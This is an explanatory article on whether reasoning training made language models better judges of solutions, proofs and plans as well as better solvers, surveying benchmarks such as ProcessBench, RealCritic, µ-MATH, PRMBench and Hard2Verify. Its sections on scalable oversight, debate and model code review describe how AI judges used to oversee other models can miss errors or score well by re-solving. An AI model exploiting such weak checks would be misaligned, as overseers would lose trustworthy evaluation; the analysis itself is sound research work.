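# Judging and generating in reasoning models: how training for long reasoning changed each, 2024–2026

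## What are judging and generating, and what did reasoning training change?

A reasoning model is a language model trained, mostly by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek followed with DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. These models and their successors solve much harder problems in mathematics, programming and science than earlier language models could. Generating, or solving, means producing an answer, solution, plan or proof from the problem alone. Judging, or verification, means deciding whether existing work is correct, or how good it is. Reasoning training mostly rewards solving. Whether it also made models better judges is hard to measure, because a model that solves more problems can score higher as a judge even if it has become no better at finding errors.

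### How reasoning models are trained

Earlier language models could already write out intermediate steps when asked. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, a study of R1's chains of thought, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) write that an ordinary model usually follows a single approach and cannot backtrack, while a reasoning model tries several, checks them and returns to an earlier point when one fails. OpenAI did not disclose o1's training recipe or its raw chains of thought, so most public knowledge of the method comes from DeepSeek, which published R1's weights and a description of its training, but not the training data.

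The paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the method in its simplest form for R1-Zero, a preliminary version that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone. The starting point is an ordinary pretrained model. For each question, the training program samples 16 responses, each with a chain of thought and a final answer, and each up to 32,768 tokens long at first (a token is a word or a piece of one). A fixed rule then scores every response. In mathematics the rule compares the final answer with the known one, and in programming it runs the code against test cases. A second reward, of equal weight, goes to responses that put the reasoning and the answer in the right places. Nothing scores the content of the reasoning. The program then compares each response's reward with the rewards of its group:

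advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and the reward depends only on correctness, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question. Training repeats this process for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step.

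During this training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew steadily longer. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced o1, reported a similar jump on the same exam, from 12% for the earlier GPT-4o to 74% for o1. o1's accuracy rose with both more reinforcement learning and more time to think. R1 went through further stages, including fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples and a last round of reinforcement learning that added learned reward models for general requests. These stages made the model more readable and useful but added little on AIME, where the finished R1 scored 79.8%. Almost all of the gain on AIME came from the simple reinforcement learning loop, which needs questions whose answers a program can check.

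R1-Zero's training did not reward judging, but the model began to do something like it in its chains of thought, writing "wait" and going back over earlier steps. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) searched the solutions of 21 models for phrases such as "let me check". These phrases appeared in 96% of outputs from the Qwen3 family and 73% from the DeepSeek family, both reasoning models, but in only 1–2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. This is weak evidence of judging, because such a phrase may be a habit of speech rather than part of a check that catches an error. Marjanović and colleagues also observed that R1's repeated checks can lack variety. Still, it seems plausible that training these models to solve problems also gave them some practice at judging.

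### Four tasks on one problem

Suppose a baker buys 7 boxes of 12 eggs and uses 30 of the eggs, and a model has to find how many are left. Generating means working out the answer, 54, from that description.

Suppose someone offers a two-line solution. Line one is 7 × 12 = 74, and line two is 74 − 30 = 44, so 44 eggs are left. Answer checking is judging only whether 44 is right. Step checking is judging whether each line is valid, usually by finding the first error. Here the first error is in line one, and line two subtracts correctly from the wrong number. A critique is a written account of what is wrong, meant to help someone judge or correct the work: "7 × 12 is 84, not 74. The subtraction is fine, so with the right product the answer is 54."

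Answer checking and step checking can give different results when errors cancel. If line two read 74 − 30 = 54, the final answer would be right and both lines would be wrong. An answer checker should accept that solution, and a step checker should flag line one. V, Rathee and Anand (2025) call these outcome verification and process verification in *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling*. Models trained to score each step are called process reward models. They take more work to train because a person or an automated method has to label every step, whereas a known final answer is enough to label a whole solution.

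Researchers studied critique before reasoning models existed. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) compared how well OpenAI's models of the time generated answers, told good answers from bad ones, and wrote critiques. They measured the last two separately because a model might detect that an answer is poor without being able to show a person why. They found such a gap on a summarization task, and it did not close as the models grew. Those models were trained only on human demonstrations, without reinforcement learning, so the result is a starting point but no guide to current systems.

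### Why the comparison matters

People hope to oversee capable models using models that judge their work. The general problem is called scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites the standard definition from Bowman and colleagues (2022), which is supervising systems that may be better than we are at most of the skills a task requires. A person who cannot check a long proof or a large program alone might be able to do so with a model that points out the suspicious parts.

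Much of this hope rests on the idea that judging is easier than generating. In *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the usual version of this idea, that models may recognize correct reasoning even when they can't reliably produce correct answers. Judging is clearly easier for some tasks, such as Sudoku, where filling in a puzzle can take an hour but checking the completed rows, columns and boxes is quick. But Saunders and colleagues themselves warned that evaluation is not always easier, and Lu and colleagues point out that judging an answer to a factual question takes essentially the same knowledge as answering it.

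Software companies already depend on models to review code. In the OpenAI post *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) write that coding systems quickly produce more code than people can thoroughly review. In a talk of the same name, Trębacz reported that a model reviews every internal pull request (a proposed change to the company's code) and that 80% of reactions to its comments are positive. That figure measures whether developers liked the comments, not how many bugs the model missed. OpenAI had tested the idea before o1, in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), where evaluators preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases on code with naturally occurring errors.

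More elaborate schemes are further from use. In debate, for example, models argue over an answer in front of a judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies a weaker judge scoring a stronger model's answers, a case that oversight will eventually have to handle. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) says it is unclear whether debate and similar schemes work on the fuzzy research tasks that are hardest to supervise, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* finds no documented case of a leading laboratory using such protocols in production.

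Discussions of whether models are "getting better at verification" often conflate two questions. The first is whether judging improved, meaning that a new model catches more of the errors in the same set of solutions than an old one did. The second is whether judging improved relative to generating. A team choosing a code reviewer mostly needs an answer to the first. Oversight depends on both, because newer models also produce the work under review, and their errors may be subtler. Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that their larger models wrote better critiques but also wrote answers that were harder to critique, so judging could improve every year and still fall behind generating.

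### Putting the two on one scale

Suppose a model solves 60% of a set of problems and, when it sees candidate solutions to the same problems, gives the right verdict 80% of the time. It is tempting to conclude that it judges better than it solves. But a coin gets half of all yes/no verdicts right, on a set with equal numbers of correct and flawed solutions. A guess at an AIME answer, which is a whole number from 0 to 999, is right once in a thousand tries. The fair comparison is how far each score has moved from guessing toward perfection:

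corrected score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

Corrected for guessing, the 80% accuracy on verdicts becomes (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 60%. Accuracy on solving stays at 60%, because guessing almost never gives the right answer. The 20-point lead of verdicts over solving therefore came from the answer format.

The correction works only if guessing scores 50%, which raw accuracy does not guarantee. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, describe a test set in which 8.3% of the responses break a rule, so a judge that never flagged anything would be right 91.7% of the time. They recommend balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on one class and its accuracy on the other (here, correct work and flawed work). Accepting everything or rejecting everything then scores 50%. The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. In their example, one judge catches 76% of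 the violations and clears 85% of the acceptable responses, while another catches 57% and clears 92%. The second judge has higher raw accuracy (90% to 85%) but lower balanced accuracy (75% to 81%).

Correcting balanced accuracy for chance gives 2 × balanced accuracy − 1, known in medical testing as Youden's J. Collot and colleagues show that this is the share of a real difference between two models that appears in the judge's results. If one model truly passes a test 10 percentage points more often than another, the difference will show up as about 6 points when measured with a judge that has 80% balanced accuracy.

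Chance correction puts guessing and a perfect score at the same points on the scale for both tasks, but gains between those points may not be equally hard to make. The chance level also varies with the question. In a question like those in the step-checking benchmark ProcessBench, someone guessing which of ten steps contains the first error will be right about one time in ten.

Judging can also be measured by how much it improves the answers a model gives. Saunders and colleagues had a model write two answers, let the judge pick one, and measured how much better the picks were than a single answer. Lu and colleagues define "verifier gain" as the accuracy of the answers a judge accepts minus the accuracy of the solver that wrote them. In principle, this is the improvement from sampling answers until the judge accepts one. These measures show how useful a judge is in practice, but the solver's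 accuracy limits the possible gain. A solver that is right 90% of the time leaves at most 10 points to gain, so the measured gain can shrink even as the judge improves. Any report of a generation–verification gap, meaning how much better a model judges than it generates on the same problems, must therefore include the measure used.

### What a judge scores by re-solving the problem

Suppose a judge cannot find errors. Given a problem and a candidate solution, it ignores the candidate's reasoning, solves the problem itself, and accepts the candidate if their final answers match. Let *p* be the probability that the judge solves the problem correctly, and let *q* be the probability that its answer matches the candidate's when both are wrong.

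If the candidate is correct, the judge accepts it exactly when its own solution is right, which happens with probability *p*. If the candidate is wrong, the judge makes a false acceptance only when it errs too and lands on the same wrong answer. That has probability (1 − *p*)*q*, so it correctly rejects with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)*q*. Averaging the two cases gives

balanced accuracy = [*p* + 1 − (1 − *p*)*q*] / 2

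With *q* = 0.25, a judge that solves 60% of the problems scores 75%. Raise its solving to 90% and it scores about 94%, with no gain in checking skill. The baseline moves with both quantities:

| Solving accuracy *p* | *q* = 0 | *q* = 0.25 | *q* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 65% | 56% | 39% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 75% | 65% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 94% | 91% |

When wrong answers never coincide (*q* = 0), the chance-corrected score equals *p*. In the earlier example, a model that solves 60% of the problems gets 80% balanced accuracy by re-solving them, which is 60% after the correction. When errors do coincide, the corrected score is *p* − (1 − *p*)*q*, which is lower than *p* but rises faster. With *q* = 0.25, it rises from 50% to 87.5% as solving rises from 60% to 90%. Judging then seems to have improved more than solving, even after the correction for chance, although the model is no better at finding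 errors. A rising score alone is therefore poor evidence of checking skill on such problems, and a judge shows that skill by scoring higher than re-solving alone would.

The formula assumes that each problem has one correct final answer, that the judge compares answers without mistakes, and that the candidate doesn't influence the judge's own solution. A persuasive wrong solution could lead the judge to the same error, which would have the same effect as a higher *q*.

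A more important assumption is that *p* is the same for problems with correct candidates and problems with wrong ones. Wrong candidates tend to come from harder problems. Suppose the judge solves 80% of the problems with correct candidates and 40% of those with wrong ones, with *q* still 0.25. Its average is still 60%, but its balanced accuracy is 82.5% instead of 75%, because success on problems with correct candidates counts for more in the formula. A judge may therefore beat the simple baseline by a few points just because it solves a larger share of the problems with correct candidates.

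Here, "flawed" means "has a wrong final answer". If half of the flawed solutions instead reached the right answer by bad reasoning, as in the egg problem with two canceling errors, the score of the judge that solves 90% of the problems would fall from 94% to 72%. If all of them did, the judge would accept sound and unsound work equally often and score 50%. So tests made of such solutions, or of proofs, which may have no final answer to compare, measure checking better than tests of answers do.

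The value of *q* depends on the source of the candidate. On a four-option question, *q* is one third if wrong answers are spread evenly over the three wrong options. On open questions it could be near zero, unless the judge and the solver tend to make the same mistakes. Lu and colleagues found this tendency in similar models: a judge accepted wrong answers more often when its own solutions were more like the solver's.

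The same study compared models before and after reasoning training, using 37 open models of up to 72 billion parameters on nine sets of problems. Average solving accuracy rose by 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and by 35.4% for Qwen3. Both became better at judging work by other model families, especially Qwen3. When judging their own work, they made fewer false rejections but more false acceptances, and their verifier gain fell. The gain may have fallen partly because better solvers leave less to improve, but that cannot explain why false acceptances rose.

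Lu and colleagues attribute that rise to a bias toward solutions that resemble the judge's own reasoning, but re-solving could also produce it. A strong model would get most of the problems it missed wrong again, often with the same answer, so *p* is low and *q* is high on its own errors. Higher solving accuracy alone would also produce the improvement on other families' work. The experiment also cut every output at 8,192 tokens and discarded those without a final answer, which probably removed many of the problems on which reasoning models think longest. It shows that judging got better or worse with reasoning training depending on whose work the model judged, but it cannot separate better checking from better solving.

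## Did reasoning models get better at finding and explaining errors in short solutions?

The first reasoning models were much better than ordinary models at finding errors in short mathematical solutions. The main early evidence comes from *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 3,400 solutions in which a judge has to find the first flawed step. Later work mostly confirms the gain, though its size depends on the kind of error and how the test is scored.

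### Finding the first error

ProcessBench uses problems from four datasets: GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH (high-school competition problems), and the olympiad-level OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve open Qwen and Llama models, none of them reasoning models, wrote the solutions, half of which reach the right final answer. Experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics then marked the earliest error in each solution, or marked every step as correct. A solution was kept only if three experts gave the same verdict, with at most five experts judging it. About 30% of the solutions were dropped during annotation.

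A judge's score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies: how often it finds the exact first error in a flawed solution, and how often it accepts a correct one. Accuracies of 90% and 60% give a score of 2 × 90 × 60 / (90 + 60) = 72, a little below the ordinary average of 75. A judge that accepts every solution has accuracies of 0% and 100%, so it scores 0.

One problem is to find the whole number *n* between 0 and 180 for which cos *n*° = cos 568°. The solution, by Qwen2-7B, first subtracts a full turn and correctly gets cos 208°. It then applies the rule cos θ = cos(180° − θ) to get cos 28°. That rule is false, because cos(180° − θ) equals −cos θ. The correct rule is cos θ = cos(360° − θ), which gives *n* = 152. The experts marked the step with the false rule as the first error, and so did QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from the Qwen team. QwQ tested the rule on θ = 30° and found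 that cos 150° is the negative of cos 30°. It never worked out that *n* is 152, so it found this error without solving the problem.

The table gives the scores of some of the judges. The first two are process reward models, and the others are general language models that the team prompted to find the first error.

| Judge | Average | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
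| Skywork-PRM-7B | 42.1 | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 56.5 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61.2 | 76.2 | 61.8 | 54.6 | 52.2 |
| GPT-4o | 61.9 | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 71.5 | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 |
| o1-mini | 87.9 | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |

o1-mini, a smaller model that OpenAI released alongside the first version of o1, led GPT-4o by 26 points on average. Its lead was widest on the hard problems. From GSM8K to Omni-MATH, GPT-4o's score fell by 26 points and o1-mini's by 11. On Omni-MATH, GPT-4o found 45% of the first errors and wrongly rejected a third of the correct solutions. o1-mini found 75% of the errors and rejected only 8% of the correct solutions.

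QwQ's lead over the ordinary models is less certain. The table's scores for open models come from a majority vote over eight attempts at judging each solution, while GPT-4o and o1-mini got one attempt. When QwQ and Qwen2.5-72B each get one attempt and always generate the most likely next token, QwQ averages only 49, below Qwen2.5-72B's 58 or 59. Generating text this way may work poorly for long chains of thought, so 49 could understate QwQ's ability, but only o1-mini showed a large gain without voting.

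### How much of the gain is better solving?

ProcessBench offers a partial check on whether judges simply re-solve the problem and compare final answers, because many of its solutions reach the right answer by a flawed route. Among solutions with a right final answer, the experts found a flawed step in 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. (Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer would have rewarded all of them, as Zheng and colleagues point out.)

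The Omni-MATH part contains 759 flawed solutions, 500 with a wrong final answer and 259 with a right one. A judge that solved every problem and only compared answers would have no reason to reject the 259, so it could catch at most 500 of the 759, or 66%. o1-mini located the exact first error in 74.8%, or about 568, so at least 68 of those solutions must have had right answers. o1-mini may have rejected some of them because it got the problem wrong itself, but a judge that did this often would also have rejected many correct solutions, and o1-mini rejected few.

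Comparing final answers therefore cannot explain all of o1-mini's score. More of it might be explained if the judge writes its own full solution and looks for the first line where the candidate's differs, which would locate many errors even when the final answers match. The later VAIR study tests more directly whether models check the argument or only the answer.

Another check is to compare how well the same models solve such problems. *RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested several of these models on samples from three of the four datasets. The table puts their solving accuracy next to their ProcessBench scores, but the two are on different scales, so only differences between models are informative.

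| Model | Solving, MATH | First error, MATH | Solving, OlympiadBench | First error, OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.5 | 63.6 | 36.3 | 51.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 82.5 | 61.8 | 44.2 | 54.6 |
| o1-mini | 81.3 | 88.9 | 49.4 | 87.2 |

On these numbers, o1-mini solved MATH problems no better than Qwen2.5-72B but was 27 points better at finding errors in solutions to them. However, o1-mini's solving scores look too low, so this gap is not strong evidence of a separate checking skill. On College Math, another dataset in the same study, o1-mini solved 20.1% of the problems at first and 44.1% after reviewing its own work, while every ordinary model started at 40% or more. A likely cause is that the scoring missed some right answers because of their format.

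Better solving looks much more important when a different set of solving scores is used. *U-MATH* (Chernyshev, Polshkov and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 900 text-only problems from university courses. GPT-4o solved 53.9% of them and o1-mini solved 82.9%. Suppose the two models solved ProcessBench problems at the same rates, and that when a model and the solution it was judging were both wrong, their answers matched a quarter of the time. Then just solving each problem again and comparing answers would raise balanced accuracy on simple accept-or-reject verdicts from about 71% to 89%. But QwQ solved 82.7% of the university problems, almost the same as o1-mini, and still scored 16 points lower on ProcessBench, even with eight votes. Better solving probably explains a good part of the rise between GPT-4o and o1-mini, but models that solve equally well can still differ a lot in how well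 they find errors.

### Process reward models against prompted judges

On ProcessBench, the best existing process reward model scored 42.1, far below GPT-4o with a simple prompt, although many researchers in 2024 expected these specialized models to do the job of finding errors. Zheng and colleagues give two reasons for the gap. A prompted model can reason about each step before judging it, whereas these reward models output a score directly. The reward models were also trained on poor labels. Math-Shepherd, for example, labeled each step without human help by having a model continue from it many times and counting how often the continuations reached the right answer. Such labels depend on which model writes the continuations, and they treat a bad step as good if later steps still reach the right answer.

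To test how much labels matter, the ProcessBench team trained a small model on PRM800K, a dataset in which people had marked individual steps as right or wrong. It scored 56.5, and on the olympiad-level problems it did about twice as well as the best existing reward model. More labels helped further. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a later model trained on a large set of step labels, reached 78.3 on ProcessBench, above QwQ but still below o1-mini, according to *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025). In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a reward model trained on automatically guessed labels scored very low and the Qwen model had the best overall result, which confirms that good step labels still matter.

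Specialized judges are hard to keep up to date. In *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report that the Qwen reward models were trained on 860,000 examples, and that newer general models outperform much larger specialized ones. Some recent reward models also write out an analysis before scoring, which makes them more like prompted judges. The one in *GPRM* (2026) checks whether a step is valid, whether it helps solve the problem, and whether later steps use it reasonably.

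### Do the critiques help?

Before RealCritic, a common way to grade a critique was to check whether its final verdict on the solution was right. A critique can pass this check even if it rejects a wrong solution for a bad reason. Tang and colleagues had people read critiques from an earlier benchmark and found that the method often fails. Of those critiques, 81% had the right verdict, but about a third of that group were of low quality.

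In RealCritic, the model writes a critique and then a corrected solution. The score is the share of corrected solutions with the right final answer. The 2,093 test cases cover five sets of mathematics problems and three sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly on science. When models critique work by others, about half of the solutions are already correct, so a model that changed nothing would score about 50%.

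o1-mini scored 65.6% on others' work, and the five ordinary models scored between 55.1% and 61.0%. On their own work, the ordinary models did harm: their accuracy fell by 1.8 to 5.1 points after self-critique, mostly because they changed right answers to wrong ones. o1-mini's accuracy rose by 3.3 points. Tang and colleagues conclude that ordinary models lag well behind o1-mini at critique even when they solve problems about equally well.

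Self-critique raised o1-mini's scores on all five mathematics sets, but lowered them by 23 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and by 28 points on science and engineering questions from the MMLU exam. The average gain depends on College Math and on ARC, a set of school science questions, where o1-mini's first answers scored suspiciously low. Without these two sets, self-critique lowers o1-mini's scores by about 3 points on average, which is within the range of the ordinary models.

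Re-solving is a problem here too, since a model could ignore the candidate solution and write a new one. The team adjusted the prompt and added a check to discourage this, but did not compare the results with a re-solving baseline. The direct solving scores can serve as that baseline. GPT-4o solved 58.6% of the problems alone and produced right corrections for 55.1% of others' solutions, so it would have done better to ignore them. o1-mini solved 59.3% alone and scored 65.6% when correcting, but this advantage also vanishes when College Math and ARC are excluded, leaving both figures at about 64%. RealCritic is therefore good evidence that o1-mini's corrections were more often right than those of ordinary models, but weak evidence that its critiques were the reason.

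### Judging when the right answer is known

Re-solving matters much less if the judge already has the right answer, as in µ-MATH, a companion to the U-MATH problems. Chernyshev and colleagues selected 271 problems whose solutions are hard to grade and collected four model-written solutions to each, for 1,084 in total. The judge sees the problem, a solution and a reference answer, and decides whether the solution is right. This can still be hard, because university problems often have answers in several parts, and one expression can take many forms (0.5*x*, *x*/2 and 9*x*/18 are equal). The main score is an F1 average over both verdicts, which differs from ProcessBench's score, and random guessing would get about 50.

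| Model | Solving (U-MATH, text only) | Judging (µ-MATH) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.9 | 77.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 71.7 | 81.5 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 82.7 | 81.0 |
| o1-mini | 82.9 | 83.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.3 | 84.3 |
| o3-mini | 92.8 | 89.6 |
| o1 | 93.1 | 90.1 |

Reasoning models got better at both judging and solving, but they improved more at solving. From GPT-4o to o1, the solving score rose by 39 points. Balanced accuracy at judging rose from 78% to 90%, a gain of 24 points after correcting for chance. QwQ scored 11 points higher at solving than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a non-reasoning model, but was no better at judging.

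R1 and o1 solved almost equally well, but o1 was clearly the better judge because it rejected 9% of the correct solutions, while R1 rejected 23%. Toloka, the data company that created both benchmarks, describes two styles of judge in its blog post *R1 is not on par with o1, and the difference is qualitative*. Lenient judges work through long derivations and compare complex expressions well, but tend to lose track and accept wrong answers. Conservative judges reject answers that are equivalent to the reference answer but written in a different form. R1 was closer to the conservative style than the other reasoning models were. Toloka sells training data and argues in the same post that better data would fix such weaknesses, so its explanation of the gap deserves some caution, but the gap itself is clear from the scores.

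### Planted errors

In another benchmark from early 2025, reasoning models barely did better at all. Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBench*, took correct solutions from PRM800K and had GPT-4o insert errors of particular kinds, such as a redundant step, a contradiction or a missing condition. The result is 6,216 problems with 83,456 labeled steps. GPT-4o scored 66.8, R1 67.8 and o1-mini 68.8, while people scored 83.8. The best process reward model, at 68.2, was level with the best prompted judges. (*Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) leaves reward models trained on PRM800K out of its PRMBench comparison, because the benchmark reuses that data.)

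Difficulty cannot explain the smaller gain on PRMBench, because the PRM800K problems come from MATH, where o1-mini beat GPT-4o by 25 points on ProcessBench. The type of error doesn't seem to explain it either. Solving a problem again would not expose a redundant step, since the step doesn't make the solution wrong, yet o1-mini's largest gain over GPT-4o was on redundant steps (65.6 to 57.0). On the other kinds of error, the two were within about 3 points of each other. The labels may be part of the reason. Volunteers who checked a tenth of the planted errors approved about 92% of them, so some of the "errors" are probably not errors. The team also tested o1-mini and R1 on only 394 problems to save money, too few to say much about a difference of 2 points. The PRMBench results suggest that the large gains on ProcessBench may not extend to every kind of flaw, although errors that a model plants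 on request may not resemble the ones that models make naturally.

Song and colleagues also used reward models to pick the best of eight answers. They found almost no relation between how well a model picked answers and its PRMBench score, so a model can be useful for choosing answers and still miss flawed steps. Math-Shepherd scored 47.0 on PRMBench, below the 50 expected from random guessing, yet it picked answers about as well as the Qwen reward model, which scored much higher.

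### Harder problems and stronger writers

By 2025, ProcessBench was too easy to separate the best judges. Some of the remaining mistakes may reflect its labels, since the first three experts agreed on the location of the error in only 48% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions. Researchers still use the benchmark, mostly for small models and new methods. On its GSM8K part, *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3.2 with a special checking procedure located 81% of errors and accepted 95% of correct solutions, for a score of about 87, compared with 93 for o1-mini with a plain prompt. DeepSeek-V3.2 can run with or without long reasoning, so this result is weak evidence of what current reasoning models can do.

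Hard2Verify, from October 2025, tests judges on much stronger work. Pandit and colleagues gave 80 recent competition problems, including some from the International Mathematical Olympiad, to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning on. Most of the problems call for open-ended responses such as proofs. Mathematicians then labeled each of the 1,860 steps in 200 solutions, and counted a step as wrong if it lacked justification or built on an earlier mistake. The written solutions are still fairly short, at about nine steps each. (On DeltaBench, which uses long reasoning traces instead, models that had done well on ProcessBench did badly.)

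The first two columns below show how well each judge finds the first error. The first uses the same harmonic mean as ProcessBench, and the second uses balanced accuracy. The third column shows balanced accuracy on whole solutions, where a judge rejects a solution if it flags any step.

| Judge | First error, harmonic mean | First error, balanced accuracy | Whole solution, balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
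| GPT-5 | 69.7 | 70.6 | 89.7 |
| o3 | 57.3 | 60.3 | 83.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.4 | 54.2 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 37.3 | 41.8 | 66.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 21.3 | 52.4 | 58.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 16.4 | 26.5 | 61.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2.5 | 49.4 | 57.0 |

The ordinary models scored far lower here than on ProcessBench. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 58.0 to 2.5 because it accepted almost everything, and the best process reward model fell from 78.3 to 37.3. Pandit and colleagues call this worse than guessing, but their baseline of 50 for guessing is too high, because a guesser would locate the first error in a nine-step solution less than half the time.

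The harmonic mean makes the difference between reasoning and ordinary models look larger than it is, because it gives lenient judges such low scores. R1 scored more than twice as high as GPT-4.1 on it, but their balanced accuracies were 54.2 and 52.4. Together, the two measures imply that R1 located more of the first errors than GPT-4.1 (about 32% versus 12%) but accepted fewer of the correct solutions (about 76% versus 93%). The verdicts on whole solutions give a fairer comparison, because guessing scores 50% there. After correction for chance, GPT-4.1 gets 18% and o3 gets 66%; OpenAI released both models in April 2025. So there was a large gap between reasoning and ordinary models on hard problems too.

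The judges ranked roughly in order of their ability to solve hard problems, and Pandit and colleagues suggest that some solving ability may be necessary for judging. They also found that errors were easiest to catch in solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the models that wrote them. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each missed more errors in Gemini's solutions than in any other model's.

The study also directly compares judging with solving by having each of the three models that wrote solutions judge its own. On nearly every problem, the model judged a larger share of the steps correctly than it had written correctly. Pandit and colleagues take this as a sign that verifying is easier than solving, but a model needs little skill at verifying to get this result. If it accepted every step without checking, its judgments would be correct for exactly the steps it had written correctly, and the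 two shares would be equal. To do better than that, it only has to flag more bad steps than good ones.

Judges on Hard2Verify mostly err by accepting flawed work. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general claim but proved it for only one input, and the judge, an open model called Seed-OSS-36B, approved the step without mentioning the gap. Zhou and colleagues studied how such mistakes arise in Qwen3-8B. On one ProcessBench problem, a solution simplifies (*x* − 16 + 100) − 25 to *x* + 44 instead of *x* + 59. Qwen3-8B repeated the wrong arithmetic instead of redoing it, and accepted the step. Zhou and colleagues suspected that the model leans toward accepting or rejecting a step before it writes anything about it. They tested this by changing its internal activations at the paragraph break before each check. Pushing the model toward strictness made it redo the sum and find the error, but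 doing so on every solution also made it reject more correct ones. Some of the difference between judges may therefore come from how strict they are rather than how well they tell good steps from bad.

Checking a solution repeatedly involves the same trade-off between catching errors and raising false alarms. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.4 mini eight times on each Hard2Verify solution and flagged a step if any run objected to it. With the benchmark's ordinary prompt, this caught about 90% of the flawed steps, but each extra run added false alarms. Rewriting the solutions as small, separate claims and checking each one independently caught about as many errors with fewer false alarms.

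## Did reasoning models get better at checking plans?

Reasoning models have become much better at making plans since 2024. They have probably become better at checking plans too, but the evidence is thinner, because most studies measure only plan-making and use a program to check the plans. Plans are a useful test of judging because most planning problems have many valid solutions, so a judge can't check a plan by solving the problem again and comparing answers.

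### What checking a plan involves

A planning problem has a starting state, a goal and a set of allowed actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it is taken, and effects, which change the state. In Blocksworld, a standard test domain, a hand moves one block at a time. The hand must be empty to lift a block, and the block must be clear, meaning nothing is on top of it. The hand can then put the block on the table or on another clear block.

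Suppose blocks A and B are on the table and C is on top of A. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Someone proposes a plan that starts like this:

| Action | Do its preconditions hold? | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pick up B | Yes, the hand is empty and B is clear | The hand holds B |
| 2. Put B on C | Yes, C is clear | B is on C, and the hand is empty |
| 3. Pick up A | No, C is on A | – |

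The plan fails at the third action, although the second achieves part of the goal. A valid plan moves C to the table, puts B on C, and then puts A on B.

Checking a plan takes one pass. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) describes a typical checking program, which reads each action, tests its preconditions against the current state, and confirms at the end that the goal holds. Many researchers use VAL for this, and *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) also uses VAL's results as a training reward.

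Finding a plan can require searching through many possible sequences of actions. In Blocksworld, three blocks can be arranged in 13 ways, and ten blocks in nearly 59 million. Blocksworld has a shortcut, which is to put every block on the table and then build the towers from the bottom up, but no known method is fast on every planning problem.

### GPT-4 as a judge of its own plans

If checking a plan is much simpler than making one, a model that plans badly might still improve by checking its own work. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested this idea before o1 in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*. They doubted it because they thought language models worked more by approximate retrieval than by reasoning, so the computational difficulty of a task would matter little.

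In their experiment, GPT-4 proposed a plan, judged it in a separate query, and tried again if it found a fault. In other runs, VAL judged the plans. The team used 100 ordinary Blocksworld problems and 100 from Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the rules but disguises the names, so an action might be called "succumb" and a precondition "pain".

| Setup | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
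| One attempt | 40% | 4% |
| GPT-4 judges its own plans | 55% | 0% |
| VAL reports only whether the plan is valid | 60% | 10% |
| VAL reports the first error | 87% | 8% |
| 15 separate attempts, with VAL as the judge | 68% | 9% |

Stechly and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was a poor judge, and that most of the benefit came from guessing many times with a reliable checker, regardless of the feedback's content. The Mystery results fit this conclusion better than the ordinary Blocksworld results, where self-checking raised accuracy by 15 points and reporting the first error worked much better than reporting only whether the plan was correct.

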